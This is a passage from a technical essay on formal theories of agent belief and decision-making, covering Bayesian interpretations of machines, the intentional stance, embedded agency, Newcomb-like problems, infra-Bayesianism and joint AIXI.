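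Under the original model, the holding machine can pass the test only if we assign it probabilities that make both memory states encode complete certainty about the same face, in which case it never learns anything. Holding and reading 1 multiplies the odds on face 1 by four but leaves a stored 1 unchanged. The odds that a stored 1 encodes must therefore equal four times themselves, so they must be zero or infinite. The same is true of a stored 0. Both states must encode certainty about the same face because a machine that is certain of one face can't become certain of the other.

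Biehl and Virgo also ask when a machine has a goal. For some reward, its action in each memory state must be the best one given the belief that state encodes. The machine that always tosses the coin meets this condition if tossing itself is rewarded. It fails if the reward is 1 for the coin ending on face 1, because it should hold after a reading of 1. The machine need not receive any reward, because the reward is part of the interpretation.

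### Consistent but false

The last row of the table describes a machine that can consistently believe something false. It holds the coin by pressing a working button, but its memory changes exactly as it would if the button were broken and every press tossed the coin. Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow such beliefs. Their test depends only on how the machine's memory changes, so moving the machine to a different environment can make its beliefs false without making them inconsistent.

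The same machine can have several consistent interpretations. One machine described by Virgo and colleagues counts how often each of two sensations has occurred, and can be interpreted as estimating an unknown bias that could take any value. Another stores only the difference between the two counts, and can be interpreted as deciding between two particular biases. The first machine can also be interpreted as deciding between those two biases, because its counts determine the difference.

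Suppose the agent has counted five 1s and three 0s. If it starts by considering every bias equally likely, it gives the next 1 a probability of 0.6. If it is deciding between biases of 0.8 and 0.2, which is how the held coin looks to it, it gives the next 1 a probability of 0.765, based on the two extra 1s. Both probabilities describe the same memory state, and both keep changing as Bayes' rule requires. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a machine's dynamics alone can't determine which of such interpretations is correct, though its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history might.

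Even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it acts. Suppose someone cuts the wire that lets the last-reading machine toss the coin, and then tosses the coin by hand before each reading. The machine's memory changes just as before, so we can still consistently interpret it as tossing the coin, even though it no longer does. Biehl and Virgo's stricter definition, for machines with goals, avoids this by requiring the actions in the interpretation to be the machine's real outputs.

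### How strict the test is

Exact updating is a strict requirement. When the agent that stops counting at a surplus of ten 1s reaches that limit, the odds on face 1 are 4^10, or about a million to one. Another reading of 1 should raise them to about four million to one, but the agent's memory can't change. Its belief is then off by less than one in a million, yet it still fails the test under the original model.

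A little noise can also prevent a machine from having beliefs that respond to its sensations. Virgo and colleagues prove that the test depends on which changes of memory are possible, not on how probable they are. If a finite machine could move from any memory state to any other after any sensation, every state it might land in would have to encode the correct posterior, so all its states would encode the same belief. If the last-reading machine stores the wrong digit even one time in a billion, then strictly speaking it can no longer have beliefs that respond to its readings. Every real memory device makes occasional errors, so the exact test suits an idealised description of the device better than the device itself. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar tests could be written for approximate updating.

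The test also accepts any next memory state when the machine receives a sensation that, under the interpretation, it had given probability 0. An interpretation can therefore pass partly by assigning probability 0 to sensations that would otherwise make it fail.

A much more general result is possible with a weaker notion of belief, which specifies only which states are possible. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it, but their proof covered only some regulators. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use the weaker notion to prove a version for all regulators in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They assume that neither the regulator nor its environment involves chance.

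Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C. Then there is a set R of acceptable combinations of thermostat state and room state, and once the system is in R it never leaves. We can interpret the thermostat in state m as believing that the room is in one of the states that R pairs with m. Since the system never leaves R, the room's next state is always among those paired with the thermostat's next state. The thermostat's beliefs therefore update consistently, provided we allow it to forget some of what it has learned.

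A doorstop can also be interpreted as having beliefs. It has only one internal state, which is always interpreted as the belief that the door is in one of the states where the doorstop does its job. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue. They leave open how to measure the difference. Proving that an interpretation exists is therefore weak evidence for belief, but the evidence is stronger when different internal states encode different beliefs.

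### Behaviour alone

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people take an "intentional stance" towards some systems, predicting their behaviour by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express this idea mathematically without referring to the system's internal states. They assume that an observer knows the system's whole policy, including what it would do after histories that never occur.

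The onlooker then looks for a "teleo-environment", an environment that also produces a success signal, which the system may never see. If the system's policy maximizes the probability that success occurs at least once, the onlooker may treat the system as believing it is in that environment and wanting that success.

Any system's behaviour is best for some beliefs and goals, so testing for this can't separate agents from everything else. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only best policy for some teleo-environment (a world paired with a condition for success). For any such policy, we can choose a world where departing from it makes success permanently impossible. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior relies on nearly the same world. A policy that involves chance is never the only best one, because if it is best, so are the deterministic policies it mixes.

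The ascribed beliefs don't always update in the ordinary way either. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent needs to succeed at least once. It succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and enters world X. Otherwise it fails and enters world Y. It can't tell which world it is in. At the next step, action A succeeds only in X and action B succeeds only in Y. The agent is probably in X, but it should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded and has nothing more to gain. Choosing B guarantees at least one success, while choosing A leaves the probability at 0.9.

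An onlooker who infers the agent's beliefs from this choice could conclude that it is sure it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding rule value-laden filtering. The agent updates on its actions, its sensations and the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded, even though this assumption may be false. In an alternative interpretation, the agent updates in the ordinary way and gives X a probability of 0.9, but a second success never counts. Choosing between the two interpretations resembles Karni's problem, because a change in what the agent wants can again make up for a change in what it believes.

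*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit. If only the second exit leads home, always leaving and never leaving both fail, but tossing a fair coin at each exit gets him home a quarter of the time. An agent without memory can therefore do best by choosing at random. In the paper's version of the puzzle, no beliefs that update by value-laden filtering fit the best policy.

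These interpretations also don't capture how an agent represents what it believes. McGregor and colleagues point out that a person who thinks a jar holds seven biscuits may not also believe that squaring the biscuit count gives 49. A probability function has to assign both beliefs the same probability, because they are true in exactly the same worlds.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to tell which interpretations are better, although Dennett thought the intentional stance was far more useful for some systems than for others. Part of the justification may be how much an interpretation explains for its length. Over ten steps with the coin, a deterministic policy specifies 1,023 actions, one for each possible sequence of zero to nine readings. Describing a world that punishes every departure from that policy requires listing all those actions first, so this interpretation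 predicts nothing new. The 18 numbers in b_0 and κ, together with a simple utility, also determine what the agent should do after every history. If the agent does it, that is good evidence for the ascription, and better evidence if its memory encodes the same beliefs. But brevity doesn't help to choose between equally short descriptions, such as the models in which the coin's faces are swapped.

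## What must an environment be like for the function to describe it?

An agent's beliefs can be consistent but false, like those of the machine that presses a working button and updates as if the button were broken. A better κ would correct that machine's beliefs. In some environments, though, no choice of b_0 and κ gives the right probabilities.

The product formula can describe an environment even if it doesn't come with a list of states, a present state that contains everything relevant from the past, or a single κ that applies at every step. If the rules change over time, the modeller can add the step number to the state and use one κ throughout. If the distant past matters, the state can be the complete record of actions and sensations, but no record ever recurs, so the agent can't learn by counting what usually follows it. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments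 with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) let each observation depend on past actions and observations in any way. They find conditions under which an agent can still earn the best possible reward in the long run, knowing only that its environment belongs to a certain countable family.

Four other assumptions are harder to give up. They concern the boundary between agent and world, the order of events, what the environment responds to, and which environments the agent considers possible.

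### A fixed interface

For the function to describe an environment, the agent must affect it only through actions and be affected by it only through sensations. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call such a model dualistic, and add that the environment has no information about the agent beyond its actions. The model is accurate for a chess program. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller.

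Hubinger and Xu, in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, spell out what such a model holds fixed. They take a POMDP, remove the reward and add the agent's internal state, such as its memory. Four maps then connect the parts:

- *observe* gives the probability of each observation in each state of the environment;
- *orient* gives the agent's new internal state after an observation;
- *decide* gives the agent's action in each internal state;
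- *execute* gives the environment's next state after an action.

If the internal state is a belief state, orienting is the belief update. The environment can change the agent's memory only by producing an observation, and the possible actions and observations never change. One example is an agent that interacts with the world through a computer. Its observations are the images the monitor can show, and its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements. The model can include a cracked monitor, because the crack is part of the environment and affects what the agent sees, but it can't include a power surge that directly rewrites the agent's memory.

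Suppose the covered coin is magnetic, and whenever it lies on 0 it sets the agent's stored reading to 1. The agent tosses the coin, takes a reading, and then finds a 1 in its memory. The usual update gives face 1 a probability of 0.8. The correct probability is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, because the coin lands on 1 and is read correctly with probability 0.4, and lands on 0, which always leaves a stored 1, with probability 0.5. If the agent finds a 0, the coin is certainly on 1, yet the usual update gives that a probability of only 0.2. The original κ still correctly describes what the sensor reported, but the agent's memory may no longer hold that report.

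The magnet also removes the reason for leaving the policy out of the belief update. The policy cancelled out because the agent's choices depended only on its history. If this agent holds after a stored 1 and tosses after a stored 0, its choices depend on the coin as well. Someone who saw the sensor report a 0 and then the agent hold could be sure the coin was on 0.

One repair is to move the boundary inwards, so that the memory counts as part of the world and looking something up counts as a sensation. The hidden state then includes both the coin and the stored digit, and a stored 1 has probability 1 if the coin is on 0 and 0.8 if it is on 1. The ordinary update now gives 0.44. This works only if the agent knows about the magnet and the magnet can't affect the agent's copy of κ or the part of the agent that does the calculation. The modeller can move the boundary again, but some part of the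 agent has to stay inside it to do the updating.

Changes to an agent's equipment are easier to handle if the modeller foresees them. Hubinger and Xu mention agents that clean a camera lens or build themselves an extra arm. The state of the lens can be part of the hidden state. The commands for the arm can be on the list of actions from the start and do nothing until the arm exists. If nobody foresaw the arm, its commands aren't on the list, so the function gives no probabilities for what would happen if the agent used it.

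Hubinger and Xu accept that the boundary between agent and environment belongs to the agent's model and not to the world itself. They point out that people kept acting after learning they were made of atoms like everything else, and suggest that an artificial agent might be just as robust. That is some reason to think an agent could keep acting after such a discovery, but it doesn't determine what probabilities the agent should then have. Theories of embedded agents are attempts to do without the boundary.

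### Later actions don't change earlier sensations

The next assumption is about order. For every history and every choice of the next action a_(t+1),

Σ_(o_(t+1)) P(o_1, …, o_(t+1) ‖ a_1, …, a_(t+1)) = P(o_1, …, o_t ‖ a_1, …, a_t)

The right-hand side doesn't contain a_(t+1), so the sum on the left must be the same whatever that action is. The coin meets this condition. After a toss, the probability that the first reading is 1 is 0.34 + 0.16 = 0.5 if the agent holds next, and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 if it tosses again.

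Now imagine a machine that shows a 1 if the agent is going to hold next and a 0 if it is going to toss, and is never wrong. The sum for a first reading of 1 is 1 if the next action is "hold" and 0 if it is "toss". Every function built from b_0 and κ meets the condition, so none of them describes this machine. Combining the machine's probabilities with a policy shows what goes wrong:

| What the agent does after the reading | Courses that fit both agent and machine | Total probability |
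|---|---|---|
| always holds | reading 1, then hold | 1 |
| holds after a 1, tosses after a 0 | reading 1, then hold; reading 0, then toss | 2 |
| tosses after a 1, holds after a 0 | none | 0 |

The total should be 1 for every policy. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate both failures with a predictor that tells an agent what it will do. If the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, the situation can't arise, so the predictor must either be inaccurate or not announce its prediction. If the agent always does what it hears, the predictor can control it by choosing which prediction to announce. A total of 2 means that two courses are possible and the model doesn't determine which one occurs.

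Time-step labels can make a reading appear to come before the action that caused it, as when a log files each reading under the start of a step and each action under the end. Sorting the events by when they happened fixes this. Everitt and colleagues note that any distribution factors into one term per step, but they also require the factors to follow the causal order, so that actions and percepts affect only what comes later.

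If the order is right and readings still match later choices, some earlier fact probably influences both. This may be a hidden common cause, like the smoker's gene. Everitt and colleagues define an agent that makes full use of such causes by treating every action it plans for the rest of its life as evidence about its next percept. They call this method an atemporal conditional. In their model, the hidden state comes first and influences both the percept and the later actions, so no effect precedes its cause. Alternatively, the machine may have examined the agent's program before the first step, in which case the earlier fact is the agent's own policy.

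### The environment responds to actions, not to policies

Suppose two agents have different policies but have had the same history and now take the same action. The function gives both of them the same probabilities for the next sensation:

P(o | h, a, π) = P(o | h, a) for every policy π

Newcomb's problem describes an environment that violates this. A transparent box contains $1,000, and the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time.

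If the agent treats its choice as evidence about the boxes' contents, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. If it holds the contents fixed and gives the opaque box a probability c of being full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000c, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever c is.

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. By the first method, taking one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with this structure are fairly common in real life, since employers and parents rarely predict other people's choices perfectly but often do substantially better than chance. An artificial agent is even easier to predict if the predictor can read its code.

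An ordinary function can get the payoffs right in the simplest version of Newcomb's problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, points out that an ordinary decision process is enough if the predictor guesses the action with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. If that accuracy is 99%, the kernel assigns probability 0.99 to getting a million after taking one box. This is wrong about the cause, since the choice doesn't fill the box, but it gives the correct average payoff for each choice.

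The method breaks down when the agent can toss a coin to decide. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, model a predictor that reads the agent's policy. If the policy takes one box with probability p, a predictor with 99% accuracy predicts one box with probability 0.98p + 0.01. With the usual prizes, this gives:

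| Probability of taking one box, p | Opaque box is full | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,000 |

The function P(o ‖ a) gives only one probability of finding a million after taking one box, but the right number is 0.01, 0.5 or 0.99, depending on the policy. The function therefore needs the policy as an input, as in P(o ‖ a, π). The table shows both arguments about Newcomb's problem. Within each row, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. In the last column, the policy of taking one box earns $979,000 more than the policy of taking both. The two sides disagree about which comparison should guide a choice, but an agent can make the second comparison only if its function includes the policy.

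An agent that learns from experience can end up with the lowest-earning policy in the table. Bell and colleagues study agents that estimate the value of each action while following their current policy, then shift towards the better action. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 finds that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, so it does that more often. As it shifts, the values of both actions fall but the gap between them stays the same, so it keeps shifting until it earns $11,000. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, every action in that policy must be the best one *given that policy*. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy for an agent that keeps exploring.

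Bell and colleagues give the practical example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, without other drivers knowing which it has chosen. The results may well favour careful driving. But once every car of that type drives carefully and other drivers know it, they start cutting in front, so journeys take longer and some of the safety is lost. The probabilities from the random trial were correct for careful driving when the car chose at random, but not when it always drove carefully.

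An agent may also need to randomise when its environment responds to its policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent must choose between two cities, and Death waits in the one where it predicts the agent will go. Suppose surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, and Death knows the agent's policy but not how a coin will land. Going to either city for certain is then worth 0, while choosing with a fair coin is worth 5. In a POMDP with a known model, by contrast, there is always a deterministic policy at least as good as any that randomises.

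Adding the policy as an input fixes the function but makes it harder to use. Bell and colleagues let the probabilities of both the next state and the reward depend on the state, the action and the policy, including for actions that the policy never takes. But even the covered coin allows far too many policies to list, so the agent can only use such a function if the environment responds to a few simple features of the policy. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) also let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what the agent *would* do. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across many such environments.

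Comparing policies and treating actions as evidence both favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but they can disagree elsewhere. Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows this with a blackmail case. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether there are termites sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are none and the owner will pay, or there are some and the owner won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house is safe, so the evidential reading recommends it. But the policy of paying costs 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while the policy of refusing costs $10,000. Paying costs more because neither policy changes the chance of termites, and an owner who would pay gets the letter whenever the house is safe.

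### The Nirvana trick

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor, presents infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that offers a way to handle predictors without putting the agent's real policy into the function. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability functions without giving them weights, and it judges each policy by its worst result under any function in the set.

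For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the set contains one world for each prediction. Under ordinary worst-case reasoning, the agent should take both boxes, because that guarantees $1,000, whereas taking one box might yield nothing. In the original form of the Nirvana trick, an agent that contradicts the prediction goes to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward.

| | World that predicted one box | World that predicted both | Worst case |
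|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A world where the prediction is wrong can never be the worst case, so the agent judges each policy by the world where the prediction is correct, and takes one box. The Nirvana reward is a formal device for excluding impossible worlds from the comparison, and the agent doesn't expect to receive it.

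Gelb's more recent version does without infinite rewards. It measures losses from 0 to 1 and puts the predicted policy in the hidden state. If the agent's action contradicts that policy, the kernel assigns no probability to any next state. The missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome. (For AIXI, by contrast, treating missing probability as death makes it the worst possible outcome.)

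The trick fails if the agent can never prove a prediction wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the million only if it predicts the agent would take one box *on seeing the million there*. An agent with that policy should get $1,000,000. But the set also includes a world where the predictor wrongly expected the agent to take both boxes, so the million is missing. The prediction was about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so nothing the agent does on seeing an empty one can contradict it. This world stays in the comparison, and the agent's worst case is at most $1,000. The agent therefore sees no advantage in having a policy of taking one box when the million is there.

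Gelb calls the missing condition pseudocausality. It requires the best policy to differ from every worse policy in at least one situation that can arise under the worse one. A little noise can restore the right answer. If the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, the probability of getting through 500 rounds without a full box is less than 0.01. Over enough rounds, an agent that takes one box when it sees the million will almost certainly contradict the false prediction, and its policy again comes out best.

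Aryal and colleagues' program also takes one box when the predictor is accurate enough, but it does so by calculating a separate value for each policy. It is given the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs in advance, so the result shows that the calculation works but doesn't test whether an agent could discover a predictor for itself.

### The truth is among the candidates

If the true environment has positive weight in a mixture, the agent's predictions converge on the right probabilities. An agent that is part of its world can't in general give the true environment positive weight. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed model of such a world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent. Kosoy argues on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than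 the agent is, and a world that contains the agent is not. Even AIXI, which considers every computable environment, has this problem, because AIXI is uncomputable and so none of those environments contains it.

An agent can sometimes recognise the truth without simulating it. A commenter on Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* imagines a learner trying to identify an unknown rule for labelling networks of points. One candidate rule gives the size of the largest group in which every point is linked to every other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links. Both are very hard to calculate for large networks, but the learner can tell them apart by asking for the label of a network in which all n points are linked to each other. The label is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. A reply accepts the example but calls such cases contrived.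 It is much less plausible that a practical agent's candidates could include an exact description of the universe.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives a mathematical exception. It constructs a class of policies that contains every computable policy, as well as the policies that are best for agents with suitable priors over that class. Agents using these policies can therefore include the truth about one another among their candidate hypotheses. The construction is theoretical, though a computation can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Even so, an agent that maximises expected reward in an unknown environment may never learn to act optimally.

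When none of an agent's candidate hypotheses is true, the harm depends on how the world differs from them. Gelb describes an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed bias, considers every bias equally likely, and sees heads and tails alternate. Its estimate settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable approximation. The table covers a coin that instead produces runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. It shows the first agent's estimate and the odds that another agent would give if it considered only two biases, 0.8 and 0.2 in favour of heads.

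| After a run of | Surplus of heads | Estimated chance of heads next | Odds on the bias of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 3 | 0.67 | 64 to 1 |
| 8 tails | −5 | 0.35 | 1 to 1,024 |
| 16 heads | 11 | 0.67 | about 4 million to 1 |
| 32 tails | −21 | 0.34 | 1 to about 4 trillion |

The estimate swings forever between about two thirds and one third, and at the end of each run it favours the side that is about to stop appearing. The agent with two candidates does worse, because it becomes more and more certain of each one in turn. Neither agent makes an arithmetic mistake. Demski and Garrabrant list other possible failures, such as poorly calibrated probabilities and bad estimates of hidden quantities, which would include the hidden state s.

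Dominance holds for every candidate, whether or not it is true, so the agent's predictions still have a guarantee. If we measure errors by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the agent's total error exceeds that of a candidate with prior weight w_i by at most log_2(1/w_i) bits. The agent will predict nearly as well as its best candidate, but that candidate may not predict well. For example, no fixed bias predicts the coin with doubling runs well. The guarantee covers only prediction, and Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume that the truth is among its candidates.

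### Sets of probability functions

Infra-Bayesianism requires less of each candidate by letting it be a set of probability functions, which is correct if it contains the true function. For example, an agent could hypothesize that every second reading is 1 and leave the other readings completely open. This hypothesis can be true even if the world is far too complicated for the agent to compute. Gelb's overview, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, describes models that merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones and leave the details unspecified, but still guarantee a certain level of performance in the detailed world.

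Gelb uses a betting game to show why an agent might want a set of probability functions instead of a single one. A powerful predictor, Omega, has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one of them, and the agent can either decline to bet or bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet is unrelated to which answer is correct, so he considers this a good bet. But his planned answers to both questions are right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask a question he will get wrong, which makes his average result 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has no single probability for which question Omega will ask. Her set includes a function in which Omega picks the worst question for any bets she plans, so she declines and loses nothing.

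Bob loses because none of his candidate hypotheses includes an Omega that responds to his policy. Bob could also avoid the loss by dropping his assumption about causes, as Gelb acknowledges. The example shows that Ingrid is safe without having to model Omega correctly, but it doesn't show that every Bayesian must lose.

Worst-case choice needs a new update rule. Suppose an agent holds two probability functions, which both give a first reading of 0 or 1 a probability of 0.5. After a 1, it has to choose action x or y. The entries are values:

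| | First function | Second function | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After reading 1, action x | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| After reading 1, action y | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Whole plan with x | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Whole plan with y | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Before the reading, the plan with x is better. If the agent reads 1 and then considers only the branches that remain, y has the better worst case, so the agent abandons its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by attaching a running total to each function. When a sensation rules out a branch, the agent adds to each total the value that the branch contributed to the plan under that function. Here that is 0 for the first function and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the second, so the agent still prefers x after the reading. If the agent has only one function, the running total is the same for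 every option and the rule reduces to ordinary updating.

Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious, using a game with two slot-machine arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. It was compared with Bayesian agents that did, and that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

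| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull in a safe world, so this regret is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times. Aryal and colleagues also report that their bounds on regret grow in proportion to time, so the bounds don't show that the average loss per step shrinks as the agent learns.

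How much a worst-case agent can learn depends on which environments its sets contain. In another of Aryal and colleagues' games, the agent knows only that one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that the other pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both probabilities may change at every step. It always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm paid more often for a thousand rounds, because its set includes environments in which the first arm then gets worse. This protects the agent from an opponent who might lower the first arm's probability once the agent switched, but it loses reward on an ordinary machine whose first arm is better. An infra-Bayesian agent can put ordinary prior weights on several such sets and learn which of them fits, so one set could include only environments in which the arms'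 probabilities never change. But the true environment still has to belong to one of the sets, and a set large enough to ensure this may guarantee the agent very little reward.

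## Can the function include the agent itself?

The function P(states, sensations ‖ actions) treats the agent's actions as inputs from outside the world being modeled. But if the agent is part of that world, its actions are events with causes like any other. Several researchers have therefore tried to include actions in the agent's beliefs, so that the agent predicts what it will do as well as what it will see.

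### A world that isn't waiting for an input

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, so Alexei can compare what different presses would produce and choose the best. Emmy has no such function because her decision is already a fact about her world. She will take only one action, and a world in which the same Emmy decides differently may be a contradiction, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others.

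The five-and-ten problem shows how including the agent in the function can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants only money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, the value of taking the $5 under ordinary conditioning is 0/0.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Suppose its program searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 earns more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider the sentence "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0."

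1. Suppose the sentence has a proof. A long enough search will find it, and the agent will take the $5.
2. The first half of the sentence is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if the sentence has a proof, it is true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
4. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, states that a system able to prove "if this sentence has a proof, it is true" can also prove the sentence itself.

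The proof therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent's choice makes the sentence true.

An agent with a κ table avoids both failures because the table has an entry for taking the $10, whatever the agent believes about itself. But that entry has to specify what else would be different. If the world contains a second robot running the same program, the table must either hold the second robot's action fixed or let it change along with the agent's. Demski and Garrabrant say the choice depends on where Emmy draws the boundary around herself.

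### Predicting actions and sensations together

The most direct way to include the agent is to treat its actions and sensations as one sequence. Each candidate ν_i then gives probabilities to both, and the agent's choice of action a after history h changes the candidates' weights:

w_i(h, a) = w_i ν_i(h, a) / ξ(h, a)

Suppose the agent with the covered coin has two equally probable candidates. In one, the hold button works and the agent holds after a reading of 1 with probability 0.8. In the other, the button is broken and the agent holds with probability 0.2. The agent tosses and reads 1, which is equally likely under both candidates. If it then decides to hold, its belief that the button works rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and it gives another 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.644. An agent that learned only from its sensations would give another 1 a probability of 0.59.

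This would be sensible if, for example, the manufacturer tested each button and gave only the agents with working buttons a habit of holding. But an agent that plans doesn't choose out of habit. If neither candidate describes how it chooses, its decision to hold is no evidence about the button, and the agent is deluding itself like the one that copied the expert with the boxes.

Wyeth and Hutter study the general version, which they call joint AIXI. It replaces AIXI's mixture of environments with a universal mixture over whole sequences of actions and sensations, then plans using the mixture's probability for each sensation after each action. The candidates in the mixture are all lower semicomputable, but the agent's own choices are not, so no candidate predicts the actions correctly. The question is whether joint AIXI can still learn to predict its sensations, which may follow a very simple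 rule.

The simplest such rule is an echo, in which the agent receives the same bit it sends. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns this rule. At infinitely many steps, the probability it gives the correct echo is at least some fixed amount below 1. The product of these probabilities over all the steps therefore shrinks to zero. Dominance rules this out for ordinary AIXI, so joint AIXI lacks dominance, the property on which AIXI's guarantees depend.

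The universal mixture, like AIXI's, is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The result changes if the agent rescales them to add up to 1 at each step. Its probability for the correct next sensation then approaches 1 in any deterministic environment that keeps producing sensations, whatever actions the agent takes.

Together, the two theorems show what goes wrong with the echo. The probability missing from joint AIXI's prediction belongs to hypotheses that produce no next symbol. After rescaling, the correct echo gets almost all the probability, so joint AIXI isn't expecting the wrong sensation.

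The negative theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, because Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about what joint AIXI will do. The harmful sequence can't be computable, since the whole history would then be computable too and the usual guarantees would apply. Joint AIXI chooses its actions by planning, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose a harmful sequence, so the theorem doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail in the echo environment. The positive theorem covers every sequence of actions, but it doesn't bound how long learning takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance.

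One proposed compromise extracts an environment from each joint candidate and updates the weights only on sensations. The resulting mixture dominates AIXI's, so it keeps the guarantees. An agent using it would still consider candidates in which its actions are evidence, but would judge them only by how well they predicted its sensations.

### Putting the agent on the same level as its world

Joint AIXI's difficulty is that the agent is harder to compute than any candidate it considers. Giving the candidates more computing power alone doesn't help, because an agent that plans over the stronger candidates needs even more.

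Reflective oracles stop this regress. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than p?", where the machine can consult the same oracle.

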